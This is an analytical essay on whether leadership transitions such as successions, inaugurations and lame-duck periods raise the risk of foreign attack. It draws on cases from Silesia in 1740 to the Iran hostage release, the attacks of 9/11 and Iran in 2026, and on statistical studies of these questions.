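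Their explanation differs from Schub's. They reasoned that a leader about to lose office might welcome a foreign crisis, because the public may rally behind her. She could then hold out for more in bargaining, so rivals who foresee this would leave her alone. However, they also found that a higher risk of becoming a target had no discernible effect on a leader's chance of losing office. If a foreign threat doesn't help her stay in power, she has no reason to welcome one, and rivals have no reason to avoid her on those grounds. The restraint they found needs another explanation, and a plausible one is that rivals prefer to wait until she has gone.

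The estimate depends on an assumption that later research has weakened. A leader's risk of losing office might affect whether rivals issue a challenge, and a challenge might also affect that risk. To separate the two effects, Chiozza and Goemans needed characteristics of leaders that affect their survival in office but do not themselves attract challengers. They chose age as one of these, because they knew of no theory that linked it directly to becoming a target. Six years later, Bak and Palmer proposed such a theory and found that older leaders were at higher risk of being targeted. This may not damage the finding much. If older leaders are also more likely to lose office, the error would have made the estimate understate rivals' restraint.

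### Better terms from the next leader

A rival may also wait because it expects a better offer from the next leader. In The Monkey Cage's *Big elections are coming in 2019* (2019), Wolford suggests that this is probably why Khrushchev walked away from negotiations with Eisenhower. Khrushchev also hoped to deny the Republicans a foreign policy success that might have helped Richard Nixon beat Kennedy. The Soviet Union captured two American airmen after shooting down their reconnaissance plane in July 1960 and released them within days of Kennedy's inauguration, which fits either motive.

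A provocation, like an ill-timed concession, may help the more hawkish candidate win or force a conciliatory one to take a harder line. Concern about this would explain why rivals tend not to challenge dovish newcomers early, and perhaps why North Korea has often waited for election results. Governments sometimes go further and make concessions to keep a friendly leader in power. Wolford cites the American plan to slow NATO's expansion ahead of Russia's 1996 election.

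Some of these reasons for restraint end before the handover. After election day, a rival can no longer influence the vote, though it can still antagonize the winner. It also knows who will take office, which removes some of the uncertainty that makes waiting attractive in Schub's argument.

A known successor can also be a reason to attack. In the worked example, a war against the hostile successor was worth as much as a war today. If that successor would also fight harder, reducing the value of a later war to 3, waiting would be worth 9.5 and the state would attack now. Wolford thinks this happened in 1912, when the Balkan League attacked the Ottoman Empire before a nationalist revolution could bring in a government that would resist more vigorously. But the Ottomans were also fighting Italy in Libya that year, which was reason enough to attack them. A nationalist government did seize power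 in January 1913, partly because of Ottoman defeats in the war with the League.

A concession from an outgoing leader may not last. Wolford (2012), in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*, analyses a model in which successors can renegotiate the settlements they inherit. A rival might then see little point in extracting a concession from a president with two months left in office. Or it might fight, if it thought a successor would find the result of a war harder to undo than a signed agreement.

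### Before and after the handover

A handover can therefore make a dispute less likely beforehand and more likely afterwards. Suppose a state and its rival have a 2% chance of a dispute in an ordinary half-year. If the rival postpones half of its challenges until the state's new leader is in office, the chance falls to 1% in the half-year before the handover and rises to 3% in the half-year after it. The new leader then faces a relative risk of 1.5 compared with ordinary periods, and of 3 compared with the half-year before the handover. The total over the year is still 4%, the same as without a handover.

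If a rival had only been waiting for a new leader to take office, a researcher who looked only at new leaders would wrongly conclude that the rival was testing them. A forecaster would need to lower the probability of a crisis before the handover and raise it afterwards.

The turnover trap is more compatible with the argument for waiting than it first appears. *Same as the Old Boss?* found the trap only where rivals could expect the new leader to last, and such a leader isn't worth waiting out. An inauguration replaces a president who has hours left with one who has four years, so a rival's reason to wait can disappear that day.

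### Two agreements at a handover

If rivals wait for a new leader, they may also delay agreements until one takes office. Two famous agreements coincided with American inaugurations. They offer some evidence on whether foreign governments or armed groups time their actions to the American political calendar, but they don't show whether handovers prevent attacks.

Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran held 52 of the hostages for 444 days. The United States and Iran settled the terms of their release on 19 January 1981, with Algeria as mediator. The plane carrying them took off the next day, moments after Ronald Reagan was sworn in, as Poynter (2015) recounts. Iran had made the agreement with Jimmy Carter, although Marco Rubio, campaigning for president in 2016, treated the release as a result of Reagan's strength.

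The handover probably explains why the plane left when it did. The money the United States had agreed to release was in place that morning, but the plane still waited until Carter was out of office. On 19 January, Iranian sources had blamed a minor hitch for the delay, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *11th-hour drama*. One version was that an Iranian signature was missing from the papers for a bank account, but Iran's negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, denied this. The sources also suspected that Iran might prefer to hand the hostages over to Reagan so that he would feel bound by the deal.

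A rival might sensibly wait for a new president's commitment because he could renegotiate his predecessor's deal, but that doesn't explain why Iran held the American hostages until Reagan took office. Reagan gave no new commitment in the minutes after his oath, and Iran lost its leverage once the hostages' plane left its airspace. A wish to humiliate Carter explains the delay more simply. Some people have alleged that Reagan's campaign secretly asked Iran to hold the hostages until after the election. A House task force reported in 1993 that it had found no credible evidence of this, but a Texas politician revived the allegation in 2023 with an account of a trip to the Middle East.

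Why the two sides reached an agreement that January is less clear. Iraq had invaded Iran in September 1980, and Iran needed its frozen money. The Shah, whose return Iran had demanded, had died in July. Iran's parliament approved conditions for a release only on 2 November, two days before the American election, which left little time for a complicated financial settlement before the inauguration. The handover may still have acted as a deadline. Reagan had called the captors barbarians, and Iran could expect to start again with a less patient president if it missed the date. That gave Iran a reason to settle with the outgoing president, even though it then delayed the release.

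President-elect Donald Trump warned in December 2024 that there would be "all hell to pay" if Hamas did not free its hostages in Gaza before his inauguration on 20 January. Qatar announced a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas on 15 January, and it took effect on 19 January. Its terms closely followed a plan that Biden had made public in May 2024, so the handover did not produce them.

Israel killed Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, in October. Hezbollah, Hamas's ally in Lebanon, accepted its own ceasefire in November, and Assad fell in December. These events could explain why Hamas was readier to settle that winter than in the summer. They do less to explain why the agreement came in the week it did, because all of them had happened by 8 December and the talks were still stuck at the end of the month. In January, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, joined Biden's negotiators and went to Israel to press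 Netanyahu in person. This timing is fairly good evidence that the handover brought the agreement forward, perhaps by weeks.

There is less evidence that anyone was waiting for Trump. Netanyahu, an American ally rather than a rival, may have preferred to give the success to Trump rather than to Biden, but he also had a domestic reason to delay. Itamar Ben-Gvir, a minister whose party could threaten the coalition, said on 14 January that he had repeatedly used his political power to block a deal over the previous year. His pressure would have held up an agreement whoever was about to become president.

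## Succession crises

If any political transition weakens a country enough to invite an attack, the death of a monarch or dictator should. The date is usually a surprise, and people may disagree about who should rule next. In the American handovers of 1981 and 2025, by contrast, everyone knew the date and who would take office in advance.

### With and without an heir

A ruler depends on ministers, generals or nobles, and rewards them with money and office. Most of them would rather keep these rewards than gamble on seizing power. After the ruler dies, they can keep them only if they agree on a replacement. If nobody has named an heir, each must prepare for a struggle, as the others are doing. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem. It can endanger the ruler while he is alive, because whoever succeeds in a coup becomes the obvious person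 for the others to support.

Naming an heir solves that problem but creates the crown-prince problem: the heir gains if the ruler dies early, and attracts followers who could help bring that about. Elizabeth I of England never publicly named a successor. In an essay for Oxford University Press, the political scientist Jørgen Møller recounts her complaint to the Scottish ambassador that the English always had their eyes on the next in line.

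The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, reduces both the elite's uncertainty about the succession and the heir's incentive to rebel. The elite know whom to support, and the heir is young enough to wait. Suppose a ruler has 10 years to live and a coup has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, the plotter dies. A son with 40 years to live can expect 30 years on the throne if he waits and an average of 20 if he rebels. If the heir is instead the ruler's brother, with 15 years to live, he can expect 5 years if he waits and an average of 7.5 if he rebels. In medieval Poland and Kiev, the throne passed to the ruler's eldest brother, so the next in line often had reason to rebel. Elective monarchies had no crown prince to fear, but the elite were uncertain who would rule next.

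Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found fewer depositions under primogeniture. The rule also put children on the throne, which nearly always caused instability. Few modern dictators have a comparable rule, and Møller thinks most avoid grooming a successor for fear of creating a rival. According to figures that Kokkonen and Sundell cite, most authoritarian rulers who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and insiders organized more than two-thirds of those removals.

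### Civil war after a ruler's death

Historians have long known that wars often followed a king's death, but a simple count of these wars would be misleading because a civil war can also cause a succession, as when nobles depose a king they are already fighting. Kokkonen and Sundell's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* addresses this problem by using successions that followed a monarch's natural death. It combines a new list of European civil wars with data on the fate of monarchs in 28 states over 800 years.

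Unrest among the nobility does not usually cause a monarch's natural death. Over many reigns, the years in which a monarch died naturally should therefore resemble other years except for the succession. If civil wars start more often in those years, the succession is probably the reason.

The timing of a king's death is close to random, but not completely. Old kings die more often than young ones, and an ageing king may already be losing control. Kokkonen and Sundell also point out in *Delivering Stability* that a disputed succession causes trouble in advance if people expect it. Some succession wars would then begin before the king died, so the comparison would understate the harm.

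Kokkonen and Sundell found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, that primogeniture reduced the added risk, and that succession wars declined drastically as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. The first finding is the firmest, because illness determined when kings died. The states that adopted primogeniture may have been more stable for other reasons. In a review of *The Politics of Succession*, which Kokkonen and Sundell wrote with Møller, Lyon (2023) notes that they had to acknowledge imperial China as an awkward case. It was among the most stable states in history but did not practise primogeniture.

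*The Changing of the Guard*, by Cornell, Knutsen and colleagues, describes the danger of a succession as a power vacuum in which rival claimants fight each other. A study of such civil wars supports the premise that transitions weaken states. Its use for crisis forecasting is limited, however, because civil wars can occur without a foreign rival, so it cannot show that outsiders took advantage.

### Wars between states

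*The Politics of Succession* covers civil and international war in the same chapter, according to European Sources Online. Møller writes that successions brought both, and that foreign powers might intervene to install their own candidate or take the throne themselves. But in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, Kokkonen and Sundell list only domestic benefits of primogeniture: fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and depositions, and longer reigns and dynasties. Under primogeniture, the elite know whom to support, but that may do little to stop a foreign king who has an army and a claim to the throne.

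Examples of foreign involvement in succession crises differ in whether the ruler's death prompted it. Prince Louis of France landed in England in May 1216, at the invitation of rebel barons, to take the throne from King John. When John died that October, his nine-year-old son, Henry III, inherited the civil war. John's death hurt Louis's chances, because barons who had been fighting John had less reason to fight a child.

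Francisco Pizarro exploited a succession war between two Inca brothers when he invaded their empire. The war helps explain why such a small force won, but it does not explain the timing of the invasion, because Pizarro had obtained the Spanish crown's permission for the conquest in 1529 and learned of the war only after he arrived.

William of Normandy is a better example, since he invaded England in 1066, within nine months of Edward the Confessor's death. But William claimed to be Edward's rightful heir, so the succession gave him a motive as well as an opportunity. Foreign leaders today almost never claim to be the lawful ruler of a neighboring country, so part of the medieval danger has disappeared.

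*A Network of Thrones* (Benzell and Cooke, 2018) provides statistical evidence on war between states by linking the family trees of Europe's Christian monarchs to records of war from 1495 to 1918. Rulers who shared a grandparent seemed somewhat more likely to fight each other, as one would expect if relatives had competing claims to the same thrones. The main finding concerns living ties, such as a marriage between one king's son and another's daughter.

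A simple comparison showed no consistent relationship between monarchs' family ties and war, but royal families often arranged marriages with dynasties they expected to fight. Benzell and Cooke therefore looked at what happened when a death broke a tie, excluding deaths that might have had a political cause, such as assassinations. They estimated that if two monarchs' only connection was a marriage between their children, losing it would raise their probability of war by 9.2 percentage points. The added risk lasted about a decade.

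In the published version of *A Network of Thrones*, war became more likely after the death of a relative whom two rulers had in common, but not after the death of a close relative who did not connect their courts. Weakness is a poor explanation, because losing a married daughter would probably not weaken an army or a treasury. Benzell and Cooke suggest that family ties carried information between rulers and made bargaining easier. Potter similarly attributes new American presidents' early crises partly to a lack of working relationships with foreign governments. In both cases, a change of people could lead to war without either side planning to exploit it.

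### Silesia, 1740

The best example of deliberately exploiting a succession is Frederick II of Prussia's seizure of Silesia, a rich Austrian province that now lies mostly in Poland. Charles VI, the ruler of Austria and Holy Roman Emperor, died on 20 October 1740 without a son, and his 23-year-old daughter, Maria Theresa, inherited his lands. Frederick's army crossed into Silesia on 16 December, 57 days after Charles's death.

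Charles had spent much of his reign trying to prevent a dispute. He had issued a decree, the Pragmatic Sanction, that allowed a daughter to inherit, and had persuaded most of Europe's rulers, including Frederick's father, to recognize it. Bavaria's ruler contested the inheritance anyway. Austria had also just lost a war against the Ottoman Empire, its treasury was almost empty, and it had only a few thousand troops in Silesia. Prussia had an army of about 80,000.

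Most arguments about opportunism rely on dates as evidence of motive, but Frederick left written evidence that he timed his attack to two successions. When he heard that Charles was dead, he wrote to Voltaire that the news had changed all his peaceful ideas. Within days he was planning the invasion with his foreign minister and a field marshal. Empress Anna of Russia, Austria's ally, died on 28 October and left an infant on the throne. In his own history of the war, Frederick wrote that her death settled the matter because Russia was now less likely to help Austria.

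Frederick did not dispute Maria Theresa's right to rule. He offered her money, an alliance and his vote for her husband as emperor if she gave up Silesia. Gelpi and Grieco's inexperience argument predicts this kind of early demand, but she refused. She fought until 1742 before ceding most of the province, and later went to war again to get it back. Other states had joined the war by then. World History Encyclopedia's *War of the Austrian Succession* lists France, Bavaria and Spain with Prussia against a coalition that included Britain and the Dutch Republic, in a war that lasted until 1748.

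The transition in Prussia, the attacker, may have mattered as much as the one in Vienna. Frederick had been king for less than five months when Charles died. His father, Frederick William I, had spent 27 years building the Prussian army and had seldom used it. If he had lived another year, Prussia might have pressed a claim after Charles's death without invading. Frederick also admitted that he wanted to make a name for himself, a motive likely to be stronger in a new ruler than in an old one.

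Frederick also invaded despite a family tie. His wife was Maria Theresa's first cousin, and the Austrian court had promoted the marriage. The tie still existed on the day of the invasion, but Benzell and Cooke's result is an average, and individual cases can differ from it.

In the summer of 1740, a careful observer could have known that the death of Charles VI would be dangerous, even without knowing when it would happen. Charles had no son, several rulers had an interest in his lands, and his army had just performed badly. A forecaster could have raised the probability of war after his death on those grounds, without believing that every royal death makes an attack likely.

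### How many royal deaths led to war?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey observed in *The Causes of War* (1973) that eighteenth-century wars often followed the death of a monarch, and he discussed these wars in a chapter called "Death-watch and scapegoat wars". His explanation rests on a general theory that states fight when they have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power", as the Hoover Institution summarizes it. A monarch's death can produce such conflicting estimates if a rival thinks the new ruler is weak and the new ruler disagrees, a description that fits Frederick and Maria Theresa well.

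Blainey's theory also suggests that a new monarch whose nobles are quarrelling is more likely to be attacked than to attack. He argued that disunity at home makes leaders less optimistic and so less likely to choose war, as Lehmann recounts in *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's fourth edition.

Even if a royal death preceded every war, most royal deaths might not have been followed by war. Finding out how often war followed requires starting with a list of deaths rather than a list of wars. Between 1700 and 1788, 23 reigning monarchs of Austria, Britain, France, Prussia, Russia and Spain died.

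| In the twelve months after the death | Monarchs |
|---|---|
| The state entered a new war with another state | Charles II of Spain (1700), William III of England (1702), Frederick William I of Prussia, Charles VI of Austria and Anna of Russia (all 1740) |
| The state was already at war and entered no new one | Leopold I (1705) and Joseph I (1711) of Austria, Frederick I of Prussia (1713), George I of Britain (1727), Philip V of Spain (1746), George II of Britain (1760), Elizabeth of Russia (1762) |
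| The state stayed at peace with other states | Anne of Britain (1714), Louis XIV of France (1715), Louis I of Spain (1724), Peter I (1725), Catherine I (1727) and Peter II (1730) of Russia, Ferdinand VI of Spain (1759), Louis XV of France (1774), Maria Theresa of Austria (1780), Frederick II of Prussia (1786), Charles III of Spain (1788) |

Only five of the 23 deaths were followed by a new war within a year, but that is still more than one would expect by chance. On a rough count, each of these states entered a new war about once a decade, so a new war would have followed about two of the deaths even if they had no effect. The relative risk is therefore about 2.

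That figure depends on a few deaths and on which states are counted. William III had already arranged for England to join the war it fought after his death. Excluding his death lowers the relative risk to about 1.7, and two of the remaining four deaths preceded the same invasion of Silesia. Including the smaller monarchies would add the wars that followed the deaths of the king of Poland in 1733 and the ruler of Bavaria in 1777, but also many deaths that are little remembered because no war followed.

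A doubtful succession seems to have been more dangerous than a ruler's death in itself. Charles II of Spain and Charles VI of Austria both died without a son, and the wars that followed grew out of widely expected disputes. Anna of Russia left an infant heir, and Sweden attacked nine months later, hoping to recover territory it had lost in 1721. When Louis XV died in 1774, his adult grandson succeeded him unopposed, and no foreign power saw an opportunity. Doubtful successions are hard to count, however, because historians remember them as doubtful partly because a war followed.

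Some rulers' deaths brought peace closer. When Joseph I died in 1711, his brother, the Habsburg candidate for the Spanish throne, inherited Austria, and Britain lost interest in fighting to unite the two crowns. Elizabeth of Russia was close to defeating Frederick II when she died in January 1762, and her successor, who admired Frederick, took Russia out of the war.

### What a new ruler can do

A new ruler may inherit a strong army but be unable to use it freely. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict*, a study of ancient China published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in June 2026, places domestic constraints at the start of a ruler's time in power. This distinguishes military strength from the freedom to use it, which arguments about succession often conflate. A rival might see an army the same size as last year's but expect the new ruler to have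 more trouble sending it to war.

In September 1741 Maria Theresa asked the Hungarian nobles for troops and had to confirm their privileges in return. Such bargains were common. Lyon reports that Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell found parliaments more likely to meet around a succession, though this effect weakened as primogeniture made the handover of power more secure.

Old rulers may also create these constraints on purpose. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Xi and Xie, argues that when ageing autocrats try to manage their own succession, they leave behind a check on the next leader's power that matters at first but does not last. The paper tests this with a measure of leaders' power built from the text of digitized books. A successor surrounded by the old ruler's appointees may be slow both to start a war and to make peace.

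A ruler who cannot easily raise an army because of such constraints should start fewer wars but may be a more tempting target. If the two effects are about equal, a study that counts all wars in the first years of a reign will find no overall effect. Valenzuela Correa and Smith found that new autocrats were, as expected, less likely than established ones to start disputes, but no more likely to become targets.

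### Iran, 2026

Ali Khamenei had been Iran's supreme leader, its highest political and religious authority, since 1989. American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026. His son Mojtaba succeeded him while the war continued.

Iran's change of leader can't count as evidence that transitions invite attack, because the transition was endogenous: Mojtaba Khamenei took office only as a result of the attack on Iran. On a list of dates, the case looks like strong support for the idea that transitions are dangerous, since Iran changed leaders and fought a major war in the same year, and Mojtaba's first weeks in power were exceptionally violent.

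Attacks that bring down a leader can distort a study that compares years with and without a new leader. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of being attacked in any year, whether or not it changes leaders, so that 1,000 country-years contain 20 attacks. Suppose also that 20% of years would bring a new leader anyway, and that a quarter of attacks bring down the leader in the same year. Then 5 of the 20 attack years have a new leader because of the attack, and 3 of the other 15 have one by coincidence. Of the 980 years without an attack, 196 have a new leader. The attack rate is therefore 3.9% in years with a new leader (8 of 204) and 1.5% in other years (12 of 796), even though a change of leader has no effect on the risk of attack.

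A researcher who compares calendar years will find 8 attacks in 204 years with a change of leader (3.9%) and 12 attacks in 796 years without one (1.5%). The relative risk appears to be 2.6, although changing leaders has no effect on the chance of an attack. The study by Qi and colleagues also used calendar years, so it could contain the same error.

Researchers can fix this by recording events by day instead of by year and counting only attacks that begin after the new leader takes power. The Archigos dataset also codes leaders removed by another state separately, so researchers can exclude them or study them on their own. Kokkonen and Sundell studied only natural deaths for the same reason. If Khamenei had died of old age and Israel had attacked eight weeks later, the case would have resembled Silesia, and the attackers' reasons would have been worth investigating.

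One could argue that the prospect of a succession encouraged the strikes, but this would need evidence of what American and Israeli leaders expected. Khamenei was 86, and Iran had no publicly designated heir. Its constitution leaves the choice to the Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics. An enemy might have hoped that killing him would set the elite against one another, turning the coordination problem into a military opportunity. The argument is coherent, but it rests on how Iran chooses its leaders, which had not changed for decades. Khamenei's age could equally have been a reason to wait, if the two governments thought his successor might be easier to deal with.

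Israel and the United States had also attacked Iran before the war of 2026. Israel began a twelve-day war in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing nuclear sites. Khamenei had been in power for 36 years by then, so his arrival in office can't explain that attack. The war of 2026 continued the same conflict.

As an autocrat's heir, Mojtaba is the kind of successor Wu and colleagues would consider dangerous. But he inherited a dispute that had already escalated to war, so his first weeks can't test their prediction.

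A new attack on Iran after Mojtaba Khamenei took power, for instance by Netanyahu's caretaker government in late 2026, would be weak evidence that successions raise the risk of war, even if it came within a year of his succession. Two states that have fought twice in nine months are likely to fight again whoever leads them. The right comparison would be with other pairs of rival states that had recently been at war and had kept the same leaders.

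## Lame-duck periods

Unlike in a succession crisis, nobody disputes who rules during a lame-duck period, so a rival that exploits the period must believe that the departing leader has become less able or less willing to act.

### What a lame duck loses

An outgoing American president keeps full legal authority between the election and the inauguration. Rubin (2021) notes in *Grounding the Lame Duck* that the Constitution sets no special limits on a president whom voters have just rejected, even in a crisis. The president still commands the armed forces and can order a nuclear strike. Staff and attention shrink, however, and so does bargaining power, because foreign governments can wait for the successor. The White House turns over all at once, whereas on average only about 16% of House members are new after an election (Rubin 2021).

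A term-limited president in the last years of office also keeps full authority, but may find it harder to make threats that others believe. A leader who threatens force and then backs down usually loses support among voters, which is one reason to take the threat seriously. That loss matters less to a president who can't run again. *War and the Re-election Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2012) cites research by Kyle Haynes that found term-limited presidents less effective at bargaining in crises, though without a discernible effect on how the crises ended. Much of the disruption of a handover can also occur without one, because senior staff leave. *Presidential Transitions are a Perilous Moment for National Security* (Blachman, Brophy and colleagues, 2023) found that, under the last three presidents to win a second term, an average of 46% of the most senior officials resigned within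 six months of the start of that term.

Only caretaker governments formally lose authority, and they usually keep it over defence. In many parliamentary systems, a government that has lost an election or its majority is expected to leave major new policies and appointments to its successor. During the 541 days Belgium went without a new government in 2010–11, its caretaker cabinet sent fighter aircraft to the war in Libya with parliament's approval. Ehud Olmert had already resigned as Israel's prime minister when his caretaker government began a three-week war in Gaza on 27 December 2008. The war ended two days before Barack Obama's inauguration, so Israel may have timed it around the American handover as well as its own.

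### The capacity argument

The argument that handovers weaken the United States rests mostly on one example. The disputed election of 2000 wasn't settled until mid-December, so George W. Bush's team lost 36 of its 74 days of preparation. The 9/11 Commission concluded that this delay "hampered the new administration" in identifying, recruiting, clearing and confirming its senior officials.

Tippett (2020) counted the Senate-confirmed posts that were filled on September 11, 2001. The Department of Defense had filled 33 of 45, the State Department 24 of 44 and the Justice Department 14 of 34. Slightly less than half of these officials had been confirmed in the previous two months. The office of the assistant secretary of defense for special operations, which had a large part in counterterrorism, had no Bush appointee. Stephen Hadley, then deputy national security adviser, later said that the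 administration had had about four months, not nine, to develop a strategy against al-Qaeda.

The Clinton administration had a similar problem in 1993. When a truck bomb exploded under the World Trade Center on 26 February, killing six people, the Justice Department was under an acting attorney general held over from the previous administration. Bill Clinton's first two choices had fallen through, and Janet Reno took over only in March. Blachman and colleagues add that officials were unsure whether the acting attorney general or Clinton's own liaison was in charge.

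The third case is the attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit on 25 December 2009. The Center for Presidential Transition's *National Security Infographic* reports that an average of 34% of top national security posts were vacant at the time of the three crises. The agency responsible for airport security still had an acting head eleven months after Obama took office.

A vacancy rate of 34% means little without the rate at times when no attack followed. The blog that published Tippett's count reported that by 8 September 2021 the Senate had confirmed Joe Biden's nominees for 27% of the top posts in the same three departments. This was a much worse record than Bush's twenty years earlier, and no comparable attack on the United States followed. Vacancies may make an attack harder to stop or respond to, but they are too common to predict one.

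### Did the attackers choose the date?

For a forecaster, it matters whether the attackers were waiting for the handover. What is known of their planning suggests that they were not.

Ramzi Yousef, who led the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, arrived in New York on 1 September 1992, two months before Clinton was elected. He spent the next six months recruiting helpers and building the bomb. After his arrest he complained that he had lacked the money for a bigger one. The attack came 37 days after Clinton's inauguration, but there is no good evidence that the two were connected.

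Osama bin Laden approved the plan for the 2001 attacks in late 1998 or early 1999, according to the 9/11 Commission, and the first two hijackers reached California in January 2000. At that point nobody knew who the next president would be or that a recount in Florida would delay the handover. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organized the plot, told interrogators that bin Laden had pressed for earlier dates, including one in the autumn of 2000, after the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon visited the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and another in May 2001, seven months to the day after al-Qaeda bombed the American destroyer USS *Cole*. Mohamed Atta, the lead hijacker, eventually chose a date after the first week of September because he wanted Congress to be in session. The CIA had tortured Mohammed, so his account needs some caution, but the hijackers' travel dates don't depend on it.

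The airliner plot is the weakest of the three examples. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab went to Yemen for training in the summer of 2009. According to American prosecutors, Anwar al-Awlaki, the cleric who directed him, required only that he attack an American airliner over American soil and let him choose the date. The attempt also counts as a transition crisis only if the transition window lasts a whole year, and a window that long would include some attacks by chance.

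The bombing of the *Cole* makes a better case for the capacity argument, although people cite it less often. Al-Qaeda killed 17 sailors in Yemen on 12 October 2000, less than four weeks before the election. An attempt on another American ship had failed in January when the attackers' boat sank, so this date was not chosen for the election either. The handover probably did affect the response, though. Clinton never received what he considered a firm enough finding that bin Laden was responsible before he left office, and Bush's advisers thought it was too late to retaliate by the time they took over. Bin Laden had expected a military response, but neither administration launched one. An administration with two more years in office would have found it harder not to respond.

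The Congressional Research Service's *2012-2013 Presidential Election Period* (2012) claims that some enemies deliberately choose periods of transition, but acknowledges that the timing may depend on when a group has the means to attack and sees its best chance of success. The 1993 and 2001 plots fit the second explanation. The report also mentions a common view that enemies prefer to strike just before an election rather than after it. This makes sense if they want to influence the result, which is a different motive from exploiting a weak government.

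### The threat to the 2009 inauguration

The handover from Bush to Obama was the first between presidents since the 2001 attacks, and Bush's staff prepared for it with unusual care. They wrote about 40 memos on national security problems and arranged clearances for members of Obama's team before the election. They also ran two exercises in which outgoing officials sat beside their successors. About 50 senior officials took part, according to Tippett. The first exercise, in December 2008, dealt mainly with how the National Security Council makes decisions. In the second, on 13 January 2009, the two teams worked through a simulated terrorist attack.

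A few days later, the two teams had to respond to a real threat. Intelligence agencies received information they considered credible that Somali militants might attack the crowd on the National Mall during the inauguration. The teams met in the White House Situation Room, and the outgoing and incoming secretaries of homeland security, Michael Chertoff and Janet Napolitano, handled the threat together. Blachman and colleagues treat this as proof that the preparation worked.

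The threat was false, and officials later concluded that one Somali group had probably invented it to get a rival into trouble with the Americans. The episode therefore shows that two administrations could work together under pressure, but not that their exercises stopped an attack. Even a real plot would not have shown that terrorists saw the government as weak that day. An inauguration would be an attractive target even if every post in Washington were filled, because it puts a president, most of Congress and more than a million spectators in one place on live television.

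Congress has since made such exercises compulsory. On 13 January 2017, Obama's team held one for Donald Trump's team that included a simulated pandemic. Obama's team also wrote 275 briefing papers, but had to rewrite several without classified material because some of the intended readers lacked security clearances.

### How much capacity is lost?

Some former officials deny that a handover makes the United States vulnerable. Joseph DeTrani, a former American envoy to talks with North Korea, calls the ten weeks before the inauguration a period of "strength and rejuvenation" in *Note to Adversaries*, written after the 2020 election. The article offers no evidence and reads more like an attempt to deter adversaries than a description of how the government works.

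The soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers who would detect an attack and respond to it are almost all career staff, and they don't leave when the president does. The Congressional Research Service notes that they also fill in for political appointees who have left. Some senior appointees stay too. In 2001 Bush kept Clinton's CIA director, George Tenet, and in 2009 Obama kept Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates.

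Even in 2001, it is hard to say how much the vacancies mattered. Blachman and colleagues point out that the FBI director, Robert Mueller, had been in the job for only a week before the attacks. But FBI directors serve ten-year terms that don't follow the presidential calendar, and Mueller's predecessor had resigned early, in June. Many of the failures the 9/11 Commission described also began long before the handover. The CIA had known since early 2000 that one of the future hijackers had an American visa, but did not put him on a watch list until August 2001. Richard Clarke, who ran counterterrorism at the White House under Clinton and Bush, urged a tougher policy on al-Qaeda five days after Bush took office, but he told the Commission that adopting all his proposals at once would not have prevented the attacks.

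The Bush administration had already been through one crisis while short-staffed. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the Chinese coast, and China held the crew for eleven days. Tippett recounts that Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy were the only confirmed appointees at the Department of Defense at the time. The two countries still settled the matter peacefully. Although the collision happened ten weeks into a new presidency, it was not a test of the new president because it was an accident.

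A handover probably does the least damage to tasks that career staff can carry out under standing orders, such as defending an airbase, and more to decisions that only political leaders can make, such as whether to retaliate for the attack on the USS *Cole*. A rival that understood this would choose an ambiguous act over a major attack during a handover, because the armed forces would respond to a major attack as usual, while an ambiguous act might go unanswered.

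### Term limits and the use of force

Lame-duck leaders can also start conflicts themselves. Zeigler and colleagues asked whether leaders who can't run again behave differently. In theory, they could be either more or less likely to start a war. They don't have to fear the voters if a war goes badly, which makes war more attractive, but they also have no reason to start one to win votes, for instance by distracting people from a recession.

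The study used data on 48 democracies with term limits from 1976 to 2000. Each of the 7,381 observations was a pair of states in one year, with one state treated as the possible initiator of a militarized dispute. The study excluded autocracies and democracies without term limits to compare leaders in their final terms with leaders of similar states who could still run. It also controlled for the distance between the two states, their relative power and how democratic they were.

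Leaders in their final terms were 0.6 percentage points more likely to start a dispute. This is a relative increase of more than 50%, because the average chance was only about 1%, but it amounts to six extra disputes for every 1,000 pairs of states observed for a year. The estimate was fairly uncertain (p < 0.10), although a second statistical model gave a clearer result. The 1% average implies that the whole sample contained only about 70 or 80 disputes.

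Outside recessions, being in a final term raised the chance of starting a dispute by about one percentage point, but during recessions it had no clear effect. Leaders who could still run became about 0.4 percentage points more likely to start disputes in a recession, while final-term leaders did not become more likely to do so. This would be expected if some leaders start disputes to win elections, though Zeigler and colleagues also suggest that leaders planning a war for other reasons may find it harder to pay for in a recession.

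The study is less clear about how rivals behave. In the standard model, final-term leaders had about 30% higher odds of becoming a target, but the margin of error ran from a fall of more than 40% to a tripling. The alternative model put the increase between 40% and 240%. The authors call the evidence mixed. It doesn't show that rivals wait for final-term leaders to leave office, although one might expect this from Chiozza and Goemans's finding that insecure leaders attract fewer challenges. However, waiting is difficult when a leader has three years left.

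The study measures whole terms, so it provides little evidence about the weeks between an election and an inauguration. A leader's final term may also be their first. South Korean presidents, for example, have been limited to a single five-year term since 1988, so by this definition they are lame ducks from the day they take office. Data on a newly elected South Korean president would therefore count as evidence about both new and departing leaders.

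### Risks taken on the way out

Rubin sorts what outgoing presidents do in their last weeks by whether it restricts people's liberty and how easily a successor can undo it. He worries most about restrictive, hard-to-reverse decisions by presidents whom voters have just rejected. A war, for example, is much harder to undo than an executive order. He argues that the Constitution already implies some limits on such decisions, which courts and Congress could enforce, and that Congress should write them into law. He includes significant foreign affairs among the actions that should be off limits.

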